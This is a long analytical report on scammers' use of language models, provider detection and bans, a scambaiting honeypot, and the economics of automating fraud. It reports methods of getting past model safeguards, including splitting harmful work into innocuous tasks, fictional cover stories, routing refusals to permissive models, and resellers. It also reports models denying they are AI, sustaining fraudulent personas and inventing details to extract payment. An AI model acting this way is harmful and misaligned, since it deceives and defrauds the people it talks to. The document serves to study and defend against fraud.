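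This would still mislead if operators bought AI as part of a wider expansion and hired 50 workers in the same month. An interruption that the operators did not choose would be more informative. For example, when 007TG closed in December 2025, its customers lost their software at the same time. An analyst could compare their later takings with those of similar groups that used other products. But 007TG's customers also lost bulk messaging and virtual phone numbers, so a ban that cut off only the language model would be a better test. That test would require the provider to share the date of the ban and investigators to know which payment addresses belonged to the banned users.

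Chainalysis has used timing in a similar way to study where scammers work. It found that since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting operations have dropped during the week of Chinese New Year, which suggests that many of the people running them are in East and Southeast Asia. Losing a language model would probably affect payments more slowly, because a target approached the week the model was lost might not have paid for another month or two. Analysts would need to follow payments for several months and account for operators who switched to another model.

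Payment records would also not show any saving in labour. If an operator used AI to take the same $3 million with half the workers, the takings recorded on the blockchain would be unchanged. To measure the saving, researchers would need each operation's staff numbers and wages.

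## How providers find and stop fraud on their models

If analysts knew when a provider banned a fraud operation, they could better measure how much the model had helped it, but the provider has to find the operation first. OpenAI and Anthropic have described parts of this detection work in their case studies. Many of their leads came from outside the companies, because most of what scammers ask a model to do looks harmless.

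### From a first signal to a ban

OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a tip from WhatsApp. The two companies see different parts of a fraud. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so it can't normally read what a persona writes, but it can see which phone numbers set up groups and which accounts people report. OpenAI can read the drafts and translations, but it can't see which account sends them. A tip about suspicious WhatsApp accounts gives OpenAI's investigators a starting point.

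OpenAI staff have also received scam texts. Someone with a Cambodian number texted Jack Stubbs, an OpenAI investigator, promising easy money for "simple tasks" (Dreazen, 2025, *Event Recap*). He pasted the message into ChatGPT, which listed several warning signs. An investigator who answers such a text can see how the fraud unfolds for a target and compare it with what suspicious accounts have been writing. OpenAI does not say whether these texts led it to the networks or arrived after it had started investigating them.

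Journalists and independent researchers have supplied other leads, including leads about the three accounts banned after AP's investigation and about the Telegram bot that advertised Claude.

Providers also use classifiers, automatic tools that flag or block certain requests. Anthropic's most detailed example of a flag that led to an investigation comes from biology. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on virus research. Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where the company does not offer Claude. Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the dating apps.

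After investigators identify one account, they look for others that belong to the same operator. The dating-app studio had spread its work across a "fleet of throwaway organizations" and its employees' own accounts, but its requests to the models passed through a proxy server in the United States. Investigators can use a shared server to link accounts registered under unrelated names. In one of its biology cases, Anthropic linked an account to a banned group because both had logged in through the same proxies.

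Investigators can then compare activity across the linked accounts. A request to translate "good morning, did you sleep well?" is much stronger evidence of fraud if a linked account is producing a daily list of victims and the amount to take from each, as one did in Date Bait. That network included ChatGPT users and an OpenAI API customer, so investigators had to connect the messages people typed into ChatGPT with the requests software sent through the API.

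After a ban, the provider shares "indicators", details that help other companies recognise the same operator. For the dating apps, Anthropic published web domains, the proxy's address, the names of two app packages and the brands it had seen. It sent Apple and Google the studio's app-store identities and details of how the apps evaded review, and told other AI labs how the studio had used their models. The public list helps companies that Anthropic might not think to contact, but the studio can also use it to see which domains to abandon.

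### What other companies can do with a tip

A model provider can stop a scammer from using its model to translate messages, but it can't close the scammer's WhatsApp account or freeze the money. According to The Signal's *Meta bans nearly 7 million WhatsApp accounts* (2025), Meta says that scammers move people from one service to another so that each company sees only a small part of the fraud. Companies share indicators with each other to try to connect those parts.

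The best-known joint case is the network behind the fake TikTok jobs, which OpenAI called "Wrong Number". SecurityWeek's *WhatsApp Takes Down 6.8 Million Accounts Linked to Criminal Scam Centers* reports that Meta and OpenAI worked together to disrupt it. The 6.8 million accounts are WhatsApp's total for the first half of 2025, and there is no figure for this case alone. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of a criminal group's size, since one worker can run dozens of accounts and software sellers supply phone numbers for registering more.

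Sharing data with police can lead to arrests as well as account closures. Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* (2026) reports that Meta shared data about suspicious activity with Thai police. In a similar operation the previous December, Meta removed 59,000 accounts, pages and groups, and the authorities issued six arrest warrants. Arresting the people who run a group may disrupt it for longer than closing tens of thousands of accounts.

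### Why single messages look innocent

In Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*, Stubbs says that scammers use ChatGPT to translate victims' messages and then help with the next reply. Honest users make the same requests, and scammers could switch to ordinary translation software if ChatGPT refused. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each exchange on its own.

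This problem was harder with the dating apps because their instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Users of a companion app know that the character is artificial, but the studio hid this from its users. It charged for messages through a separate part of the app, so Claude's conversations did not show the charges either. An investigator had to compare the conversations with the apps themselves to recognise the fraud.

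Some scammers reveal their intent through what they ask a model. An operation that very likely worked from Nigeria asked OpenAI's model how to reach wealthy people in Latin America with social media adverts, how to hide its location and how to avoid a platform's advertising restrictions. An aggressive marketing firm might ask any one of these questions, but together they are suspicious. A scam worker who uses ChatGPT only as an interpreter gives the provider much less evidence.

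### What refusals can stop

Refusals work best when a user states a harmful purpose. For *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, Reuters tested six chatbots, which mostly refused when the request said the emails were meant to defraud older people. They agreed after mild persuasion or a simple cover story, such as a claim that the emails were for a novel.

Anthropic saw a similar weakness in a case of malicious software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly harmful requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into small, ordinary-looking tasks. Romance baiting is already divided this way. In tests by Gressel and colleagues, safety filters did very badly on its friendly early messages.

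Anthropic now tests how Claude handles romance scams before it launches each model. It told WIRED that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout 97 percent of the simulated conversations. Gressel and his colleagues replied that the test probably covers whole frauds, including the request to invest, so the result is weak evidence about the friendly phase. In its statement, Anthropic did not give the number of conversations or define an appropriate response, so their objection is hard to check.

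Even if the 97 percent figure is reliable, Claude could stop a smaller share of scammers, because an operator who finds instructions that work may be able to keep using them. Managers in some compounds already share successful instructions with their workers. The figure also measures how the model behaves, not how often Anthropic detects the person using it.

The researchers also repeated their test of whether models would hide being an AI on newer models. When asked only whether it was an AI or a bot, Claude Opus 5 never admitted it, and ChatGPT 5.5 admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations. Both admitted it when told that using AI to deceive people was unethical, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. A model that always answered this question truthfully would have revealed the deception to dating app users who asked, because Claude replied to them directly. It would do little against a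 worker in a compound, who can delete the answer before sending anything.

Safeguards can also be weaker when a model is used through an API. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions added on claude.ai than through the API without them. An operator who wants automatic replies needs the API. Some API customers also have agreements that the provider will not keep their conversations, so investigators have much less to examine later.

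### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI publishes more fraud cases. By October 2025 it had reported over 40 networks that broke its rules, including hackers and political propagandists as well as scammers. Its fraud reports usually describe where a network seems to be, what it used ChatGPT for and what the scammers said about their victims. These reports are useful for comparing methods but contain few counts.

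Anthropic's account of the dating apps has more numbers and technical detail, including the number of personas, users and messages over two weeks. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges it sampled, which is more informative than a general statement that safeguards are imperfect. In its August 2025 announcement, Anthropic had said that it planned to prioritise research on AI-enhanced fraud and cybercrime.

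OpenAI and Anthropic do not say how many accounts they banned in the Poipet network and dating app cases, how long the operators had been active before anyone noticed, or whether they later returned. Readers cannot tell from a list of bans whether a provider caught a network after three days or after a year. There are also no figures for honest customers banned by mistake, which matter because a provider could catch more scammers by treating every foreign romance as suspicious.

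### Operators who come back

OpenAI says that large scam centres very often try to start again after a ban, with some changes to avoid detection. One network asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, after many people online had discussed them as a sign of AI writing. That change might fool a suspicious target, but it would not help much against an investigator who could see the accounts' payments, logins and earlier requests.

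A determined user can return quickly after a ban. In its biology case, Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the network that had connected the platform to Claude. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. This operator was serving scientists, so a scam group might have less skill or patience, but a group that earns thousands of dollars a day has a strong reason to try again.

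Resellers of model access make it easier for banned users to return, because the provider may know only the reseller and not its customers. The dating-app studio got much of its access this way. One reseller account in Anthropic's biology cases served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The provider may have to separate one customer's activity from another's using the text alone. Banning such an account can interrupt several operations, but the customers can then go to a different reseller.

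Providers can look for suspicious accounts as well as suspicious conversations. Anthropic says it often disrupts accounts from these reseller networks through its broader checks for account abuse. Such checks can catch a romance scammer even if none of their messages look suspicious, though the provider may not learn that the user was a scammer.

### Several models in one operation

An operator who uses several models can also continue after losing access to one. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the biology platform automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. A fraud operator could likewise use another model for the few messages that ask for money, and Claude's provider would see only the pleasant conversation.

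Sharing information between AI companies helps most in these cases. OpenAI said in February 2026 that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and not always to one model. It had earlier linked a political influence operation exposed by Anthropic to an actor that OpenAI had already banned, and it credited Anthropic's detailed report for the connection. The dating-app studio used each model for a separate task, so the companies that supplied the image editor and the reply suggestions might have had no reason to suspect fraud until Anthropic told them.

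Sharing stops helping when an operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system ran on local models, so the ban ended the design work but left the finished system running. A scam group could likewise use Claude to build its software and a local model to chat with targets.

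Many people who use open-weight models rent them from a hosting company. That company could in principle look for scammers among its customers, though the model's original maker would not see their activity.

### Schneier's warning a year later

In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier, 2025), a short comment from June 2025 on one of OpenAI's reports, security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that this window into criminals' work would be "brief". He argued that the models had not been good enough the year before, and that by the next year the people misusing them would run their own models.

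That had not happened in every case by late 2026. Date Bait, the Poipet network and the dating apps all used commercial models, and the providers could see much of what they did. In *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (August 2026), Schneier himself quoted OpenAI's report on the Poipet network and called the scope of the operation impressive.

Scammers have several reasons to keep using ChatGPT. It is easy to use and has a free version, and a compound needs no technical staff to give workers access. A ban has little effect if a worker can open another account. Insiders also told Gressel and colleagues that their bosses forbade Chinese models for fear of surveillance. That fear makes less sense for a model that runs entirely on the group's own machines, but managers may not make the distinction.

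People with access to local models sometimes still choose commercial ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT, although China's wider strategy for such operations emphasises local open-weight models. OpenAI says it cannot tell why they used ChatGPT.

However, these cases cannot show how many scammers have left the providers' models. A group that moved to a local model in 2025 would not appear in any provider's 2026 report, and its absence would barely change those reports. Schneier was wrong about how complete the change would be, at least on his timetable, but he may have been right about some of the most capable groups. Finding those groups would take evidence from outside the AI companies, such as seized computers or testimony from former workers.

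Even that evidence could become scarcer if operators needed far fewer workers and moved from large compounds to apartments. Erin West, a former prosecutor who leads the anti-scam organisation Operation Shamrock, told WIRED that large compounds are currently investigators' "big window" into the business.

### Three scam checks for every scam

OpenAI often points out that people also use ChatGPT to protect themselves from scams. In October 2025 it estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. OpenAI's newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* had published the estimate about a week earlier and attributed it to Stubbs. He also estimated that "scam checks" account for around 15 million messages a month worldwide.

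It is unclear what the ratio compares. The newsletter counts three people protecting themselves for each "scammer attempt". Dreazen's account of Stubbs' talk compares "scam-detection interactions" with attempts, and the October report compares how often each use occurs. OpenAI has not published a method or defined an attempt, which could be one message, a whole conversation or an account.

The amount of scam use implied by the ratio depends heavily on whether it compares messages or people. If it compares messages, 15 million checks a month would imply about 5 million scam messages. The dating apps alone produced 2.36 million messages with Claude in two weeks, or about 5 million a month. A single automated operation on another company's model would then have matched all the scam use that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. If the ratio compares people, three users who each check one text would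 be compared with one worker who may be chatting with a hundred targets.

OpenAI can also count scam checks more easily than scams. A user who pastes in a text and asks "Is this a scam?" makes the purpose clear, but a scammer may simply ask for a translation, and OpenAI can include only the misuse it recognises or estimates. This probably makes the ratio look better than it is. The words "up to" also make three the top of the estimate, but the newsletter and Dreazen's account omit them.

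The evidence that people commonly use AI to check for scams is stronger. The newsletter cites a survey of 1,034 American adults by the polling firm TrueDot, and reports that 36 percent of adults, but only 16 percent of older people, had used AI to help spot a scam. TRM Labs also found that many people mentioned ChatGPT in scam reports because they had used it to check a suspicious offer.

The ratio does not show how much money the checks save. OpenAI says that for every scam operation in its October 2025 report, it saw the model correctly identify the scam for someone. It does not say how often ChatGPT reassured a person who was being defrauded. People have to be suspicious before they ask, and someone who has spent two months falling in love with a scammer may not be. Stubbs believes that giving everyone an easy way to check will prevent far more harm than banning scammers. The ratio does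 not test that claim, though he could be right, especially about crude text messages.

### CHATTERBOX, a model that plays the victim

Researchers at the University of California San Diego have used language models to study scammers. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, CHATTERBOX, a decoy (or "honeypot") that poses as a potential victim and keeps the conversation going.

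Researchers created 37 personas aged 30 to 79, each with a biography, a daily routine and AI-generated selfies. The personas had accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky, where software liked and reposted popular content and waited for strangers to write. A researcher decided which messages to answer and picked a stock greeting, and a model then wrote the replies. People had to approve the first ten exchanges with each stranger and check longer conversations at regular intervals. They ended any conversation that did not look like a scam.

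The model had instructions to draw useful information out of scammers. If a scammer suggested another messaging app, the persona asked which apps the scammer used before settling on WhatsApp. If the scammer asked for money, the persona acted confused by the payment method, which gave the scammer a reason to offer another account or wallet. The researchers wanted these details because banks, exchanges and police can use them to trace or block payments.

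Over seven weeks starting in July 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted the personas, and the researchers engaged with 568 of them. Conversations that got past the opening exchanges averaged 44 messages over almost eight days. The longest had 487 messages and lasted 46 days. The model cost about $2 a day at peak use, excluding the phones and the researchers' time.

| What happened in the conversations | Result |
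|---|---|
| Scammer asked to move to another app | 63.4% of conversations |
| First mention of another app | after about 11 messages |
| Scammer gave a cryptocurrency address | 2.9% of conversations |
| First cryptocurrency address, where there was one | after about 74 messages |
| Scammer tried to be likeable | 95.7% of conversations |
| Scammer used urgency or scarcity | 6.7% of conversations |

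These figures help explain why detection is difficult. The scammers usually tried to move the conversation off the social network long before they mentioned a payment, so the messages there would have been mostly small talk. They rarely used urgency, which people often learn to treat as a warning sign. The researchers had a language model sort the conversations by tactic, so the last two percentages are less certain than the message counts.

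Spokoyny and colleagues also found a message that a scammer had apparently meant to paste into a chatbot: "I like sincere, meaningful ways of communicating, please improve this sentence." Of the 13 voice recordings the personas received, four were AI-generated imitations of Elon Musk.

Ariana Mirian, who founded BeeSafe AI with two of the paper's authors, presented further results in August 2026. SC Media's *Talk to the LLM* reports that the team had tracked over 1,000 conversations. Scammers asked to change platform in about two thirds of them, typically after 25 messages, and asked for money after about 60. Mirian said that most of the scammers were still human and did not use AI much.

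Her finding and the insiders' accounts of using ChatGPT every day could both be true. A scammer who translates each message with ChatGPT is still a person, and the recipient has little chance of spotting the translation. The samples also differ, since some of the scammers who wrote to CHATTERBOX used "alaye", a codeword Nigerian fraudsters use to recognise each other, while the insiders came from Southeast Asian compounds. Mirian's result is therefore better evidence against widespread full automation than against the use of AI for writing.

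CHATTERBOX ran on two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and later Kimi-K2, which the researchers rented from a hosting company. If these models could keep a scammer interested for weeks, a scammer could use them the same way on a victim, and OpenAI and Anthropic would not see it. The comparison between scammers and victims is imperfect because the scammers wanted the conversation to continue and wrote about two thirds of the messages.

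The system is more useful for gathering information than for wasting scammers' time. Scammers sent it about 21,000 messages. At 30 seconds each, these would take roughly 176 hours, or 22 eight-hour shifts, which would barely affect a large compound. Collecting a few hundred working payment addresses could do more damage if exchanges froze them quickly. In Y Combinator's *BeeSafe AI*, the company says it has collected tens of thousands of real conversations and identified thousands of "mule" accounts, which criminals use to move stolen money. It also says its work has helped stop payments before victims lost money, but gives no figure for the amount saved.

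## Which steps of an investment fraud can run without people

CHATTERBOX kept scammers talking for up to 46 days, and an operator could presumably use similar software to keep a victim talking. But an investment fraud also needs targets, accounts, phone numbers, a convincing trading website and a way to move the money. People did some of this work in every case described so far. Whether operators could replace these people with software depends on which steps it can do and whether it costs less.

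### From finding targets to laundering money

The table counts ordinary software as automation, because several steps became automatic without a language model.

| Step | Automation so far | Who does the work now |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Real operations: advertising systems and phone-number screening | Marketing firms, and workers who search profiles |
| Accounts and phone numbers | Real operations, mostly with older technology | Sellers of phone cards, identities and ready-made accounts |
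| First contact | Real operations: bulk messages and a chatbot receptionist | Workers and software |
| Weeks of chat | Real operation: two weeks on paid dating apps. Not shown in an investment fraud | Workers, often with a language model's help |
| Live calls | Real operations, according to police: voice bots that screen victims. Tests only: complete short scam calls. Not shown: months of calls | Callers, some using altered faces or voices |
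| Fake trading site | Real operations, with ordinary software | Developers who sell copies, and managers who control the figures |
| Asking for the money | Tests only, for small sums | Senior specialists, mentors and retention agents |
| Collecting and laundering it | Not shown from start to finish | Victims, who make the first transfer, then money mules and brokers |

The supply of accounts is already highly automated. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's cybercrime assessment, describes a Latvian group that ran a "SIM farm", devices holding SIM cards for other criminals to use. The farm had at least 1,200 devices and 40,000 cards, and its customers created over 49 million online accounts. That is more than 1,200 accounts per card, although the group may have used up many earlier cards. People still have to buy the cards in countries with few checks and carry them to the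 devices. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a security company's warning that AI is making phone farms much easier to set up.

Europol also says that cryptocurrency investment fraud now reaches victims largely through adverts on very large online platforms. The platform's software chooses who sees each advert, so the targeting is automatic.

Europol reports that fraud centres increasingly use voice chatbots to screen victims by telephone before a human operator takes over. It does not name a centre or say how many victims the bots reject. Video calls usually still involve a person, though deepfake software gives fraud centres more choice about who that person is. In The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), the researcher Julia Dickson compares the software to a mask that lets a man appear as a beautiful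 woman.

Money laundering depends more on people and physical places. GI-TOC (2026), a research organisation that studies organised crime, describes launderers using money mules, cryptocurrency, financial apps and physical assets, often at the same time. Europol calls desks that exchange cryptocurrency for cash a critical service. A mule is useful partly because the bank sees a real person with a real identity, which a chatbot cannot supply by writing messages.

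### Asking for the money

A model can ask for a small payment. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) instructed ten models to offer free patio furniture and collect a $70 delivery fee in advance, or half of it if the buyer hesitated. Each model also played the buyers, who ranged from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61 percent), usually by the third turn.

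These buyers are a poor guide to how people would behave, because their instructions said that they wanted the furniture and were in a simulation. In one conversation, the model playing the seller stopped its pitch and warned the buyer not to send money. The buyer, played by the same model, treated the warning as a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack an AI system. The seller then resumed its pitch, and the buyer paid.

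The sellers' behaviour is more informative. Eight of the ten models went along with the scam in almost every conversation, and one refused every time. In 133 conversations, the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, yet the buyer still paid. But when guarded buyers objected to paying a stranger, three models mostly agreed to payment on delivery. An operator would consider that a lost sale, and might prefer a human specialist for a victim with $50,000 to invest.

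Guarded buyers paid in 21 percent of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam, compared with 87 to 92 percent for the other types of buyer. Some sellers overcame guarded buyers' objections by inventing a name or phone number. Squire concludes that models' willingness to run this scam now limits it more than their ability does. That is reasonable for a short request for $70, but much less certain for a fraud in which the seller must explain for weeks why a withdrawal has not arrived.

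### What a month of chat costs

Chat takes more workers than any other step, so the estimate below compares a language model with a person over one 30-day conversation. Providers price text by the token, which averages about three quarters of an English word.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the persona | 20 a day, or 600 in total | Half of a 40-turn day, based on the test dialogues by Gressel and colleagues |
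| Text read before each reply | 4,000 tokens | Assumed length of the instructions, summaries and recent messages |
| Text written for each reply | 200 tokens | Assumed, including reasoning the target never sees |
| Model price | $1 per million tokens read, $5 per million written | Illustrative round figures, not a provider's quoted price |
| Worker's time | 30 seconds a message, or 5 hours in total | The fast pace used earlier for the dating apps |
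| Captive worker | $300 a month for 364 hours | A guess at the cost of food, lodging and guards |
| Hired worker | $900 a month for 176 hours | Close to the basic pay of callers in Tirana |

The model reads 2.4 million tokens for $2.40 and writes 120,000 for $0.60, so the conversation costs $3. Five hours of work cost about $4.10 with a captive worker and $26 with a hired one. These figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the software and supervising workers.

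Two bills suggest that the $3 estimate is about right. Squire spent $18.12 on both sides of 1,200 conversations. If they averaged seven messages, each message cost about 0.2 cents, compared with 0.5 cents in this estimate. A month-long conversation should cost more per message because the model has more history to read. CHATTERBOX's bill peaked at about $2 a day. Even at that rate for all seven weeks, each reply would have cost about 0.9 cents.

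Changing the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Change | Model | Captive worker | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $4.10 | $26 |
| 7 messages a day, as on the dating apps | $1.05 | $1.40 | $9 |
| Worker needs 60 seconds a message | $3.00 | $8.20 | $51 |
| Model at a tenth of the price | $0.30 | $4.10 | $26 |
| Model at five times the price | $15.00 | $4.10 | $26 |
| Model rereads the whole conversation, averaging 20,000 tokens a reply | $12.60 | $4.10 | $26 |
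| Model rereads everything at five times the price | $63.00 | $4.10 | $26 |

The number of messages affects the cost of labour and the cost of the model about equally. The price of the model and how much text it rereads matter much more, and together they move the model's cost from $0.30 to $63. The insiders who told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was cheaper than API access could therefore have been right about the models and software they knew in 2024 and 2025.

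The most important assumption is that a model and a worker persuade the same share of targets to pay. Replacing a captive worker with a model saves about $1.10 per conversation. If each paying victim loses $10,000, one fewer victim in every 9,000 conversations would cancel that saving. The saving from replacing a hired worker would be canceled by one fewer victim in about 440 conversations. If the model won one extra victim in every 1,000 conversations, it would bring in another $10 per conversation, over three times what it cost. The experiment in which 46 percent complied with a model and 18 percent with a human cannot be used to estimate the difference in payment rates, because it measured compliance with requests to install a free app.

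*Your Token Is Gone (2026)* proposes that defenders steer a scammer's model into harmless but lengthy tasks to raise the cost of running it, since the operator pays for every reply. A tenfold increase would raise the cost of a month's chat from $3 to $30. That could make a fraud unprofitable if it takes small sums from a few of its many targets, but it would have little effect on one that takes life savings.

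### When replacing forced labour pays

The Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues studied had about 260 chat workers. At the assumed pace, they could handle about 19,000 month-long conversations at once. Their upkeep would cost $78,000 a month, and the model would cost about $57,000. Using the model instead would save about $21,000 a month, or about $255,000 a year, which is less than half of what the woman in Lake County lost.

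JURIST's *UN calls human trafficking for cyber-scam operations a ‘wicked problem’* reports that workers had daily targets equivalent to thousands of dollars, far above the estimated cost of about $12 per shift for a captive worker. A boss therefore has more to gain from increasing what captive workers bring in than from cutting their upkeep, so giving them ChatGPT fits these incentives better than replacing them with it.

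Operators have more reason to replace captives with software if captives become expensive or hard to keep. If guards, bribes and repeated moves raised the monthly cost to $1,000 per captive, a conversation would cost about $14. Gressel and colleagues point out that software is also less exposed to raids, because an operator can move it without moving hundreds of people.

An operator who pays wages has more reason to automate, and one with no staff probably has the most. A small group could start with a model and never build a compound. Automation may therefore spread through new fraud groups while existing compounds keep their workers.

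### Whether conversation is the bottleneck

One view is that if conversations cost less to run, scammers can profitably pursue many more targets, including the less promising ones whom workers in scam compounds now drop. Squire makes the same argument about small scams, which are profitable only at a scale that used to require paying many people to talk to targets.

Suppose a fraud takes $500 from each person who pays. With hired workers at $26 a conversation, about one target in 20 must pay to cover the cost. With a language model at $3 a conversation, one in 167 is enough, so an operator could profitably pursue poorer or more skeptical people. The change is much smaller for a compound that uses captive workers, which already needs only about one in 120 to pay.

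The opposing view is that reaching victims, getting accounts and cashing out limit the business more than conversation does. In support of this view, OpenAI concluded that distribution plays a significant part in a scam's success, however much AI the scam uses. The call centres' costs also support it. They paid a $1,350 marketing fee for each Swedish depositor. If one Swedish lead in 14 made a deposit, which was the usual rate, the fee came to about $96 a lead, or 32 times the estimated cost of a month's chat.

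Setting up a profile can also cost more than using a model for the conversations. Gressel and colleagues report that the identity documents scammers use to set up dating or social media profiles cost $70 to $100. If a platform closes a profile after a few days, the operator loses more than the model would cost for 20 conversations.

OpenAI compared only operations that used AI, so its finding can show that reach separated the more successful ones from the rest, but not how fraud as a whole changes when it costs less to talk to targets. Evidence from individual workers is mixed on whether targets or workers' time ran short. Duncan Okindo's bosses demanded at least ten conversations at all times, which suggests that willing targets were scarce. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil usually had over 100 chats in a shift, and a worker with that many may well have run out of time before he ran out of targets.

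Scammers may find it harder to scale up cashing out than reaching victims. In *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes* (Ang, 2025), the researcher Jacob Sims argues that banks have a clear reason to stop scams because fraud takes money and trust from them, whereas social media and messaging apps gain traffic from criminal activity. Meta, which owns several of those apps, says it does not want scams on them and fights them aggressively. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) notes that scammers reveal their mule accounts only late in a conversation. Software that brought many more victims to that stage would also expose more accounts to banks and police, and the operator would need to replace them.

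The second view has better support for compounds with captive workers, because these compounds already spend little on having people talk to victims. The first view applies better to groups that pay wages or have no staff, and to frauds that take small sums from many people.

### Whether automation would reduce trafficking

Ling Li, who has studied the compounds and co-wrote the study by Gressel and colleagues, told Ang that language models may eventually take over the later steps of romance baiting as well as first contact. She fears that this would weaken the fight against scam centres. Foreign governments often pressure Cambodia, Myanmar and Thailand after one of their own citizens is kidnapped or killed, and those governments may lose interest if fewer of their citizens are at risk. Police would also have fewer escaped workers to act as informants.

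Stephanie Baroud, a criminal intelligence analyst at INTERPOL, doubts that AI will end trafficking. She expects criminal networks to use their established trafficking routes for other purposes. Li and Baroud could both be right, because scam compounds might need fewer captives while traffickers sell people into other forms of forced labour.

AI may also change whom scam compounds traffic. *Cyber Scamming Goes Global*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that scam centres now seek to traffic data scientists and software developers. It describes a computer engineer from Myanmar whose captors forced her to help develop and integrate AI. This one case does not show how common the practice is, but it is a clear example of AI creating demand for forced labour.

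There is no sign yet of a large fall in the number of people held captive and forced to send scam messages. ICAT's *Forced into Crime* (July 2026), a statement by an international group of anti-trafficking agencies, still put the number of these trafficking victims in the hundreds of thousands.

The cost estimate gives some reason to expect the number of captives to fall slowly. A boss saves little by replacing a captive with a model, and can sometimes collect a ransom for releasing a captive. Raids and border controls could therefore affect the number of captives more than falling model prices do, though they might also push operators to automate sooner.

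### Forecasts of autonomous fraud

INTERPOL expects financial fraud to grow significantly over the next three to five years. Gulf News' *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442 billion in 2025* gives the main reasons for this forecast as the wider availability of AI and low barriers to entry. That growth could come from people with better tools as well as from software working alone.

INTERPOL says AI agents can already run complete campaigns, "from reconnaissance to ransom demands". Ransom demands are part of extortion, so this is weak evidence about investment fraud, which depends on winning an investor's trust. INTERPOL also says AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable, the same ratio that Chainalysis found for revenue. If INTERPOL took its figure from Chainalysis, that figure has the same weaknesses.

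Europol expects criminals' use of AI agents to raise the threat from online fraud to "unprecedented levels". ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* adds that Europol foresees agents carrying out entire criminal workflows. But Europol still describes them as a "developing" driver of crime. The established uses it reports are more limited, such as coding help, call-centre scripts and voice bots that pass victims to people.

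Gressel and colleagues describe full automation as inevitable. They argue that criminal groups will copy competitors who profit from it and that raids will make captive labour harder to keep. They also argue that falling prices will help a transition they have already seen begin in first contact and early trust-building. The first two reasons are plausible predictions about how bosses will behave, while the third rests on insiders' reports.

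Yet they also expect people to keep extracting the money, because this requires improvisation and a mistake can waste weeks of work. They are therefore predicting automated conversation more than a fraud without people. In the Myanmar division, automating all the chat would still leave about 40 people in other jobs. If the software brought in more victims ready to pay, the division might need to hire more people for those jobs.
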